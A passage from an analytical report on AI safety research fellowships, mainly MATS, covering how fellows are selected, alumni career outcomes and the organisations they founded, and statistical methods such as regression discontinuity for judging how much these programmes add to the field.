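| Machine learning engineering | 40 | 75 |
| Software engineering | 60 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Soft skills | 80 | 70 |
| Final score | 59 | 70 |

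Without the multiplier, the physicist would have scored 77 and comfortably beaten the student. If the language model had judged the physicist's experience to be adjacent, the two would have tied at 70. MATS advertises that it looks for talent other programmes overlook and welcomes technical people with no machine learning experience, but its formula made it harder for such people to get in. Kidd reports that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, which gives the formula some support, but research experience includes work in distant fields.

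MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write their applications unless a task expressly allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule. Applicants could spend hours on their answers and be rejected based on a language model's grades.

For winter 2027, MATS has added more direct tests. All applicants start with a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental research who get past that stage also take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research judgement, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. The tests should help a physicist who codes well but has an unusual CV.

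Applicants also influence the final matches, which MATS makes from mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams. If Anthropic and Redwood both ranked the same person first, and that person preferred Redwood, a matching process of this kind would normally place them with Redwood and give Anthropic its next choice. In a lab's own fellowship, the same person could only accept or decline the lab's offer.

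### Selection as a service to mentors

Kidd described MATS's selection of fellows as "something like a service to mentors" and has backed leaving the choice almost entirely to them. If a mentor distrusts CVs and wants to set a task instead, MATS will help to run the task and find people to mark it. Kidd likes this approach best because the task can closely resemble the real research. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, asks applicants to spend about ten hours investigating something about a model and then present what they found.

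A practical reason for the arrangement is that MATS has many more applicants than places, while its mentors volunteer their time and can stop whenever they like. A mentor who gets a poor match may not come back.

This arrangement also gives lab researchers a lot of influence over who enters the field, even though a nonprofit runs admissions. MATS decides who reaches the mentors and how many fellows each mentor gets. After that, an Anthropic researcher can favour the sort of person Anthropic would hire. Mentors in Anthropic's stream want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is a sensible request from a busy team but disadvantages slower, more original thinkers.

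MATS places little weight on broad knowledge of AI safety when it selects people, mostly because mentors don't ask for it. Kidd thinks this may be a weakness. MATS tries to make up for it with seminars and contact between streams. Otherwise, fellows who know only their own project could struggle to choose a good next project once they no longer have a mentor.

The fellows still vary in age and education. Kidd put the median age at 27. About 20% had not finished a bachelor's degree, about 15% already had a doctorate, and the oldest person in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60.

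### What a lab gets from mentoring

Lab mentors get help with their own research. In the Anthropic stream, the programme starts with researchers pitching projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, and from the second week each works on an assigned project. The researcher who pitched the project becomes its main mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Fellows may pitch ideas too, but they usually spend months on a question an Anthropic researcher wanted answered.

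Some mentors in other streams leave more of this to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor that autumn gave fellows wide latitude and invited ideas the mentor had not considered. A cybersecurity stream, however, assigned the project's direction.

When MATS asked mentors from the winter 2023–24 cohort about the benefits of mentoring, one of the four most common answers was "advancing my particular projects". The others were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor and advancing AI safety in general. The median mentor also thought that support from research managers had let them get 10% more done. Mentors asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could provide, so they probably see supervision as more than a chore.

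The lab can also assess potential hires over a long period. A fellow who does the ten-week programme and a full extension may work with the same mentor for more than a year, compared with four months in Anthropic's own fellowship. The lab pays none of the stipend, housing or computing costs, so Coefficient Giving is in effect paying for part of Anthropic's recruitment. Redwood and Apollo get the same help, which is probably worth more to them because they have less money to spend on recruiting.

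Labs hire some researchers directly from MATS. One alumnus said in the programme's 2024 survey that they were about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic and would pause their doctorate "for the foreseeable future". Hubinger has been one of the most influential mentors in MATS's history, and he considers the programme one of Anthropic's main recruiting routes.

Fellows also benefit from the contact. MATS concluded from the 2024 survey that the most valuable mentors were experienced people with time to spare, several of them safety researchers at leading AI companies. But 82% of alumni said other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. MATS would therefore keep much of its value if the labs withdrew their staff.

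A later survey, answered by 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of how MATS helps people's careers. Alumni most often credited the programme with better research or technical skills (32 people). Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS's written summary puts connections and credentials ahead of skills, but these counts suggest that alumni valued all of them about equally. The summary also gives the shares who were at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab", but these categories overlap and aren't clearly defined, so the shares can't show where people went.

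### What alumni were doing in 2024

MATS's 2024 survey is older but a better guide to where alumni went after the programme. In the first half of that year, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

| Current work | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
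| Independent alignment research | 29% | 21 |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Other | About 21% | 15 |

MATS combines the first two groups to report that 78% were doing alignment work, but the two groups were in very different positions. Someone with a job on a safety team has colleagues and a salary, while an independent researcher may be living on a grant that runs out in six months. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Some of the remaining fifth stayed interested in safety, including a postdoctoral researcher who thought about alignment in their spare time.

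The 49% includes people in safety jobs at frontier labs. MATS did not count them separately from people at nonprofits, so the survey does not show how many of the 49% joined the independent field. The 29% doing independent research were clearly part of it, at least when they replied.

MATS originally listed five alumni in capabilities work but later corrected its account. Two should not have been in the report because they had not finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24. Two of the remaining three replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, so the 1.4% represents one person.

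MATS still published all three job descriptions. Two of the alumni worked on pretraining at Anthropic, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, and would probably dispute that this was capabilities work. Including the two late replies would have made the share in capabilities 3 out of 74, or about 4%, which is still low but nearly three times the published figure.

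More than half of the alumni did not reply. People who had left safety research probably had less reason to fill in a questionnaire from a safety programme, so the real share in safety work may well have been lower than 78%. MATS also had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part in the programme.

### The spring 2024 extension

Fifty people applied for a MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024, and 36 got in after endorsements from their mentors and a review of their research plans. MATS followed up about five months after the extension ended and heard from 18 of the 36.

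MATS reports that most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and succeeded. Several tried and failed. At least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. One person did get a technical job at a lab, but it was unrelated to safety.

Eleven of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety. Six were doing independent research and four were working on a doctorate. Three had no job, course or other paid position. MATS puts the share with jobs at established safety organisations at 6% in one place and about 17% in another, which would mean one or three people. One fellow had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research.

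These results look poor compared with what the mentors had expected. The extension followed the winter 2023–24 cohort, whose mentors had told MATS that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some fellows chose a doctorate and MATS followed up slightly before the year ended. But mentors may also have overestimated how much a good project helps when an employer wants several years of experience. Many of the fellows worried about this requirement, and some mentioned employers advertising for people with three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience.

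The follow-up shows that about six months in the programme did not guarantee a lab job, even for fellows whose mentors had endorsed them. It covered eighteen people from one cohort, so it can't show what happens to MATS fellows today. Lab safety teams have grown since 2024, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year.

MATS saw it as a partial failure on its part that some fellows were unemployed. It planned more career coaching and wanted to identify earlier which fellows had visa problems, gaps in technical skills or no plan beyond working for one favourite employer.

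### Eight safety roles for each one in capabilities

In a later online discussion, Kidd said that MATS alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. That would mean about 11% of the alumni in these two kinds of role worked on capabilities, several times the 1.4% from the 2024 survey.

Part of the difference comes from who was counted. The survey covered only people from the first four cohorts who replied. Kidd's ratio came from career data that follow alumni over time, which could include people who never answered a survey. Later cohorts might also have been more likely to go into capabilities work, and some early alumni may have moved from safety to capabilities after 2024.

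Kidd's ratio refers to employed alumni. If that excludes independent researchers, the comparable survey figure is 35 people in safety jobs to one in capabilities. Adding the two late replies makes it 35 to 3, or about 12 to 1. This is fairly close to 8 to 1, so alumni may have moved towards capabilities much less than the two headline figures suggest.

For funders considering MATS, 11% is the safer assumption, because it is newer and probably less affected by who chose to reply. The figure is still rough, since two people could classify the same job differently. For example, an engineer who makes Anthropic's training runs more reliable might call that safety work if they took the job to help a company they consider careful.

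Kidd thinks a ratio of 8 to 1 is very good for safety because far more people already work on capabilities, so each new safety researcher makes a larger difference. Others worry more about alumni who go to the labs, including some who work on safety there. The ratio can't settle that argument because a safety researcher at OpenAI counts the same as one at a university.

MATS's more recent placement rates have the same limitation. In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood, but MATS did not break that number down by organisation. In January 2026, Kidd repeated the 80% figure and said it included independent researchers living on grants. By the autumn, MATS was reporting 75% for alumni from before 2026. The rate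 may have fallen because jobs had become harder to find, or only because the newer figure includes more people who had finished recently and were still looking.

### Organisations that alumni founded

MATS has probably contributed most to the independent field through the organisations its alumni have started. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up. Some alumni founded one together, so there are fewer organisations than founders, and not all of the organisations will last.

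Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is one of the best known. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a MATS alumnus. In the 2024 survey, a respondent wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Founders can't really know what they would have done without MATS, but they are better placed than anyone else to judge.

The reply about Timaeus was more cautious. Timaeus, a nonprofit co-founded by another alumnus, Jesse Hoogland, studies how a model's abilities and inner structure develop during training. The respondent said it was "very hard to say" how much influence MATS had, and thought that something like the same research agenda would probably have appeared anyway. MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year, which is a substantial gain in a field this young.

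Two other replies fall between these. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. The respondent for PRISM Eval thought MATS had sped things up by more than six months and made the result much better, and that nothing might have happened without it.

The new organisations have begun to supply mentors. Apollo has two streams in the winter 2027 cohort, on monitoring AI agents and on the science of scheming, and Timaeus staff have also mentored fellows. A fellow whom Anthropic hires may come back as a mentor too, but an organisation like Apollo also adds jobs outside the labs. Apollo can also influence the labs, which can use its tests on their own models and may later hire its researchers.

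### A track for founders

For a long time, MATS trained researchers, some of whom happened to become founders. In autumn 2026 it opened a track for aspiring founders. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that the field has more promising ideas than people able to lead them, and that funders have more money than they can use.

The track is open to founders, managers and capable generalists, and some mentors want people from outside AI safety. One stream's criteria include experience such as helping a start-up grow as an early employee or spending five successful years at a leading consultancy. An applicant with that background might score poorly on the formula for experimental research, which emphasises research and machine learning.

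Fellows get weekly guidance from people who have built organisations. One mentor is Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the course where MATS found its first participants. Erwan's fellows spend the first week or two deciding what to build and the rest of the programme building it. They meet Erwan for half an hour at least twice a week and can call at other times.

Other mentors invest in start-ups or give grants. Halcyon does both, and lets fellows who want to build a product or an organisation work on anything in AI safety, biosecurity or critical cybersecurity. It expects them to have a rough idea but not a polished pitch. Such mentors can help founders find funding much faster, though founders may also shift their plans towards what the mentor wants to fund.

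Some projects in the track will not lead to a new organisation. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems, wants help with events and operations. One Halcyon project matches thousands of people in its contacts database with jobs at companies Halcyon supports. MATS names no frontier lab among the organisations in this track, so fellows are less likely to work on a lab's research or do a trial for a lab job.

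The first founding fellows finished on 4 December 2026, and those who won an extension will have another 6 to 12 months. It is too early to know whether their organisations will survive. A new nonprofit can easily take more than ten weeks to raise its first grant.

MATS has also created a residency for experienced researchers, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. The first residents start in early 2027. One of its three tracks is for people founding an organisation or a new research agenda, and another amounts to a two-year research job. The third is mainly for experienced people moving into AI safety from nearby fields, but MATS also recommends it to alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

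## What placement figures can and cannot show

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work on AI safety or security, and Constellation reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort. A programme can reach such a rate by training people well, or by admitting people who were already on their way into the field. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know what similar people did without the programme. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, checked 17 programmes for such a comparison and found that none had published one.

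### 647 LinkedIn profiles

Even the simpler question of where fellows work now has only rough answers. In the largest public attempt to answer it, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. No frontier lab runs any of the nine, so the data include people from the labs' own fellowships only if they also took part in one of these.

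Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, then judged whether each person worked in AI safety. He counted about 80% as still in the field, most of them at nonprofits. A commenter was surprised that the figure was so high and asked what definition he had used. Clay replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Someone who makes a bank's chatbot more reliable, for example, could have been counted either way.

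The data also leave out everyone who doesn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay thought the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have gone back to ordinary software work have less reason to list a few months of safety research, so the share of all alumni still in the field is probably below 80%.

Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs, and in which roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. He gave no figure for the labs' safety staff and did not say which labs the 30 worked for. His other figures put only a loose upper limit on the number of safety staff. If 80% of alumni work in safety and most of those are at nonprofits, then nonprofits employ more than 40% of all alumni. That leaves less than 40% doing safety work at universities, governments, other companies and the frontier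 labs combined.

The 4.5% is also an average over very different programmes. Several of the nine specialise in policy, and their alumni are less likely to become engineers at a lab. If all 30 people had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of the MATS profiles, so the 4.5% is not a reliable estimate for MATS alone.

Clay looked at repeat fellowships more systematically and found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, so around 13 must have done both. About 20% of alumni of ERA, a Cambridge programme, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people may need six months of support to change careers where others need three.

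When someone completes more than one fellowship, each programme can take credit for the same person. Someone who goes from ERA to GovAI and then to a government institute raises both programmes' placement rates, so a funder who adds up the two programmes' successes will count one researcher twice.

### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes she audited. She used AI to search for what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

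| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

The audit included the Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra, so the two zeros apply to them too. MATS was one of the more open programmes, since it published the response rate for its 2024 survey. It also warns that its 2025 survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

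Some of the most impressive figures appeared where readers were least able to check them. LASR Labs, a research programme, gave its 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts. Talos Network, a policy programme, gave its 70% rate in an appeal for donations, though it included the underlying numbers (58 out of 83). BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Thomas-Walters also found organisations that contradicted themselves from one page to another, which she attributed to figures changing over time rather than bad faith. Readers face a similar problem with Anthropic's figures for hires and offers.

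The audit prompted at least one organisation to publish more. ML4Good, which runs introductory training and was not among the 17, released an assessment it had used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks and is one of the cheapest programmes in the audit. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp had needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

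Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 people from three of the camps. About two thirds had written something about AI or AI safety, which could count as success by a generous measure. Only 21 had no publications in the area before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. After Arb excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, eight people (7.9%) remained who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

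Arb's survey gave a much wider range. Four of the 24 people who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment research. But nearly 250 people had attended, and if the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the share falls to 1.6%. Readers can't work out such a range when the response rate is missing. Arb settled on 5–10% and estimated that the camp spends about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, which compares well with a one-year retraining grant. Even the eight people might have entered the field anyway, because the camp attracts applicants who are already interested in it, as Arb acknowledged. To rule that out, Arb would have needed to follow similar people who did not attend.

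### When a placement adds a researcher

Thomas-Walters argued that a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow would not have got there without the programme and the employer could not have filled the job equally well with somebody else. Otherwise, the programme has only moved a researcher from one place to another.

Her conditions can be turned into a formula:

Researchers added = F × p × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

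Here F is the number of fellows, p is the placement rate, a is the share of placed fellows who would have entered the field anyway, and r is the share of their jobs that employers would otherwise have filled just as well.

Suppose a hypothetical programme has 100 fellows, 70 of whom go into safety work. If half of the 70 would have entered the field anyway, the programme accounts for the other 35. If employers would otherwise have filled 60% of those 35 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added 14 researchers. It can truthfully advertise a 70% placement rate, which is five times its counterfactual effect.

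Nobody has good estimates of a and r, and the result changes a great deal with both.

| Would have entered anyway (a) | Jobs otherwise filled as well (r) | Researchers added from 70 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 34 |
| 50% | 60% | 14 |
| 70% | 80% | 4 |

A high placement rate may even be a bad sign. Suppose a second programme recruits physicists and civil servants who have barely heard of AI safety. It places only 40 out of 100, but only four of those 40 would have entered the field anyway. After the same 60% deduction for jobs, it also adds about 14 researchers. A funder who compared only placement rates would choose the first programme, although both add about the same number of researchers.

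The formula also changes what a programme appears to cost. A four-month place on Anthropic's terms costs roughly $125,000, so 100 fellows would cost $12.5 million. In the first invented programme, that is about $180,000 per placement but almost $900,000 per researcher added. The fellows' papers also have value, so a funder shouldn't count the whole sum as a training cost.

The formula assumes that a and r are unrelated, which may be wrong. People who would never have entered the field without a fellowship are often beginners, and employers may find it easiest to replace beginners. In that case r would be higher for them than for fellows in general, and the programme would add fewer than 14.

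To estimate a, an evaluator has to find out what happened to comparable people who did not get a place. Estimating r means asking employers, and Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to doing so. This was the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which had noted 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied. Managers may be biased towards the person they chose, but they would be describing a decision they had just made.

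### Dividing the gain between labs and everyone else

The total of 14 still overstates the gain to the independent field, because some of the new researchers will work at a lab. Suppose six join a lab's safety teams and the other eight go to nonprofits, universities or government institutes.

Some fellows may also have left independent jobs to take part. If three of the fellows the lab hires came from nonprofits that could not replace them, and the lab would otherwise have left their new posts empty, the independent total falls by three. These three are not among the 14 because they were already in the field.

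| | Lab safety teams | Independent field | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| New researchers | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Moved from nonprofits to the lab | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Net gain | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The programme has placed 70 people, and the independent field has five more researchers than it would have had without the programme. With seven more such moves, the field would have had two fewer instead, and the placement rate would still have been 70%.

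A programme could fill in most of this table from what it already knows. Applicants state their current employer, and most fellows' later employers are public. Whether a nonprofit replaced someone who left is harder to find out, but the field has few enough nonprofits that an evaluator could ask them.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would exaggerate what a programme does, because the fellows were stronger to begin with. A fairer comparison uses near misses, meaning applicants whom the programme rejected with a score just below the cutoff. Thomas-Walters recommended a standard method of this kind, known as regression discontinuity. It needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment that depends on them, as Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explain. For a fellowship,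 an evaluator would go through these steps:

1. Take every applicant's score from the selection process and find the cutoff.
2. Choose an outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters proposed full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
3. Find out the outcome for fellows and rejected applicants in the same way, for instance from their public profiles.
4. Keep the applicants whose scores are fairly close to the cutoff. Fit one line through the results above it and another through those below it.
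5. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them.

In symbols, the effect is

τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

where X is an applicant's score, c is the cutoff and Y is the outcome. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome for people with score x. The first term is the value that this average approaches as scores fall towards the cutoff from above, and the second is the value it approaches as scores rise from below.

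Suppose a programme admits everyone with a score of at least 70. Eighteen months later, 80% of fellows work in safety, compared with 25% of rejected applicants, a difference of 55 percentage points. But at the cutoff, the estimated rates are 60% for fellows and 45% for rejected applicants. The fellowship raised the chance of a safety career by 15 points for people near the cutoff, and the other 40 points come from comparing strong applicants with weak ones.

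Differences between groups can even hide the direction of an effect. Cattaneo and colleagues work through a study by Erik Meyersson of Turkish towns that elected Islamic mayors in 1994. Young women in those towns were less likely to have finished high school than women in towns with secular mayors. But among towns where the election was very close, women were more likely to have finished high school where an Islamic party had won. The overall gap had more to do with which towns voted heavily for an Islamic party than with what their mayors did.

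The method works only if people just above and just below the cutoff are alike in other ways. Some evidence suggests that selectors in AI safety can't separate applicants very finely. A senior researcher went back to earlier judgements of 60 junior researchers and rated their promise again. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two people who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Scores may still separate good applicants from poor ones, but a gap of half a point near the cutoff probably reflects luck as much as ability.

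Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff is unreliable if staff move favourites above the cutoff after seeing their scores. An evaluator can check whether an unusual number of people scored just above it, and whether earlier experience or education also rises sharply at that point. If people just above the cutoff already had far more publications when they applied, the evaluator can't attribute the whole difference in their careers to the fellowship.

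Few fellowships have one clean cutoff. MATS, for example, used its composite score only to choose which applicants reached the mentors, and about one in five of those applicants received an offer. If a place raised the chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, and a fifth of the applicants just above the cutoff got one, the jump at the cutoff would be only four points. Detecting a jump a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people.

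MATS could get a sharper comparison from its mentors' rankings. In each stream, an evaluator could compare the last few applicants who received an offer with the first few on the waiting list who never did, then pool the results across streams.

### Near misses in Dutch science

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) made this kind of comparison among recent PhDs in the Netherlands who competed for an early-career grant of €250,000. Every winner of the grant has a higher score than every loser. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers and followed them for years.

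| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. There was no such jump between other neighbouring ranks, such as between narrow winners and slightly stronger ones, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

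The grant made scientists more successful in their careers but did not lead to more publications or citations. The earlier award may have impressed later reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal. Many applicants who narrowly missed the grant also stopped competing, even though they had not left academia or moved abroad.

Having a fellowship on their CV might get someone a safety job even if they learned little. The programme would then deserve credit for the placement but not for making them a better researcher. An evaluator should therefore look at fellows' later work as well as their employers.

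Fellows may do better than applicants who were narrowly rejected partly because rejection discouraged those applicants. Without the programme there would have been no rejection, so the comparison can make a fellowship look more useful to the field than it is. The comparison can also understate a fellowship's value, because a narrowly rejected applicant may get into another fellowship, and the evaluator would then be comparing two fellowships. Clay's figures suggest that applicants get into another fellowship often enough to matter.

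Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came, so that good candidates try again. A fellowship could easily do the same by email.

The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. When other researchers repeated the comparison with 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of funded applicants near the funding cutoff won later grants, compared with 18% of unfunded ones. They too concluded that funded researchers did better mainly because they applied again more often. The Dutch study is therefore a good model for such research, but its results are a poor basis for estimating how much an AI safety fellowship helps.

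### How many people a study would need

Most fellowships are too small to evaluate alone. Suppose 70% of fellows would go into safety work, compared with 50% of similar people without a fellowship. Under the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of people needed in each group of a simple randomised comparison is

n ≈ 7.85 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

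Regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised trial because every fellow has a higher score than every rejected applicant, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of the score. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, David McKenzie gives the sample size multiplier as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between an applicant's score and whether they get in. The multiplier is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff and 4 if they are spread evenly around it. A US Education Department report, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, puts the usual figure at three to four.

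Those multipliers assume that the evaluator uses everyone's results. In practice, an evaluator leaves out people far from the cutoff because a straight line may not fit their results well. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that leaving these people out raises the multiplier to between 9 and 17.

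| Design | Multiplier | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | 1 | 90 |
| Regression discontinuity, all scores used | 2.75–4 | 250–360 |
| Regression discontinuity, distant scores dropped | 9–17 | 810–1,530 |

The bottom row would require seven to 13 cohorts as large as MATS's biggest, more fellows than MATS has ever had. The multipliers come from schools and test scores, so they are only a rough guide to fellowships. Rejected applicants are plentiful, so the comparison group could be larger, but that would cut the number of fellows needed by about half at best.

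People who turn down a place, or who get in despite a low score, weaken the comparison further. In one of McKenzie's examples, a randomised trial needs 264 people in total, while a regression discontinuity study of the same effect needs 6,568 if crossing the cutoff raises the chance of treatment by only 60 percentage points.

Thomas-Walters acknowledged the problem and suggested pooling applicants from several programmes. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as safety work and put their scores on a common scale. The result would still be an average, so one excellent programme could make several useless ones look acceptable. If pooling is impossible, she would settle for a plain comparison of fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. This needs fewer people but leaves some of the difference in ability between the two groups uncorrected.

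A small study could also mislead. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that a study with 100 people might miss a worthwhile effect, leading readers to conclude that the programme had failed. Another commenter pointed out that not finding a difference isn't evidence that there is none. Reporting the range of effects that fit the data would help, because readers could see that a result of "somewhere between 5 points worse and 35 points better" isn't a reason to close a programme.

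### The dispute over evaluation

Kidd objected that MATS exists mainly to get people into safety careers as fast as possible. A fellow who would have found a job anyway still helps the field by starting a year earlier, but the formula above counts that as zero. In the invented programme, 35 people would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship got each of them started a year earlier, the field would have gained up to 35 years of research, less whatever other candidates would have done in the same jobs. Thomas-Walters agreed that speed counts and replied that it makes evaluation easier, since the time until someone's first safety job is simple to measure for both fellows and near misses. So far, MATS has had to rely on alumni's own guesses about how much time it saved them.

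Others pointed out that a few fellows may produce most of a programme's benefit. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good explained that it might admit 15 people but run the course mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would miss those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make its largest difference for those near the cutoff.

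Her answer is only partly convincing. Even if nine out of ten star fellows would have done just as well alone, the tenth might found an organisation that employs 30 people. A near-miss study could not test, for instance, whether Apollo Research would exist without MATS. Thomas-Walters accepted that the method is better suited to narrower decisions, such as whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, than to deciding whether a programme should exist.

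A programme can also be useful without changing its fellows, because it saves employers time if it has already sifted through 2,000 applications and watched the best candidates work for months. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. But who benefits depends on the programme. MATS screens people for any employer that trusts its judgement. When Anthropic screens its own fellows and hires the ones it likes best, Anthropic gets most of the benefit. A nonprofit benefits mainly when it hires someone Anthropic passed over or couldn't persuade to join.

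The sharpest disagreement was over randomisation. One commenter, who compared the programmes with projects in global health, proposed that MATS draw lots among its best applicants for a single round. Chance alone would then separate those admitted from those turned away, and a much smaller sample would be enough. Kidd replied that weaker matches would waste the time of MATS's volunteer mentors, who want only the strongest fellows. Kidd also expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, and thinks every cohort matters too much to sacrifice part of one for results that take 6 to 18 months.

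This is a reasonable objection to a lottery among all the top applicants. It is weaker against a lottery among people whom a mentor already considers equally good, as another commenter suggested, provided that applicants know the rules in advance. It does not apply to a study of past cohorts, as Thomas-Walters pointed out. Such a study would use existing scores, so it would not change any admissions or take up mentors' time.

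A study of past applicants needs some safeguards. People gave programmes their details to apply, so an organisation should ask for their consent or establish another legal basis before it tracks their careers. A programme that runs its own study could also withhold a bad result. Commenters recommended publishing the plan before anyone sees the data. They also suggested that someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted should decide who counts as working in safety. Another commenter warned that scores may not mean the same thing across panels. A programme can check this with little effort by comparing two assessors' scores for the same application.

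According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but has not published the results. Kidd thought the funder might evaluate the programme better than an outsider, because judging safety research takes specialist knowledge. Critics replied that a funder compares possible grants, which is different from measuring what one programme changed. They also wanted the results published so that applicants and other donors could learn from them.

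Careful follow-up can lead an organisation to change its programmes. Leaf, which runs fellowships for students, got disappointing results from a rigorous study of its 2023 residential programme, according to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Leaf then gave residential programmes a lower priority and planned to expand its online courses.

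## Whether there are enough places outside the labs

A fellow can join the independent field only if an employer outside the labs hires them or a funder pays them to work alone. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, Weronika Żurek (2026) wrote that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the whole field's workforce in the September 2025 count.

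Żurek doesn't explain the number, but it also appears in an April post by Kairos and Constellation (2026), *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. Kairos is a nonprofit that supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme. A footnote lists 20 programmes, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose 2026 numbers were projected from public and private information and from actual figures up to late 2024. Kairos and Constellation do not seem to have published the calculation.

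Far fewer than 2,000 of these people will be looking for a first job in the field. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 people for a single round of SPAR, at least a fifth of the total. The April post describes SPAR as a step on the way to MATS. The projection probably also double-counts anyone who does two programmes in a year.

### How many jobs employers advertise

Żurek also analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. The analysis, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), sorts some of the employers by type.

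| Employer | Jobs advertised in three years | Jobs asking for research skills |
|---|---|---|
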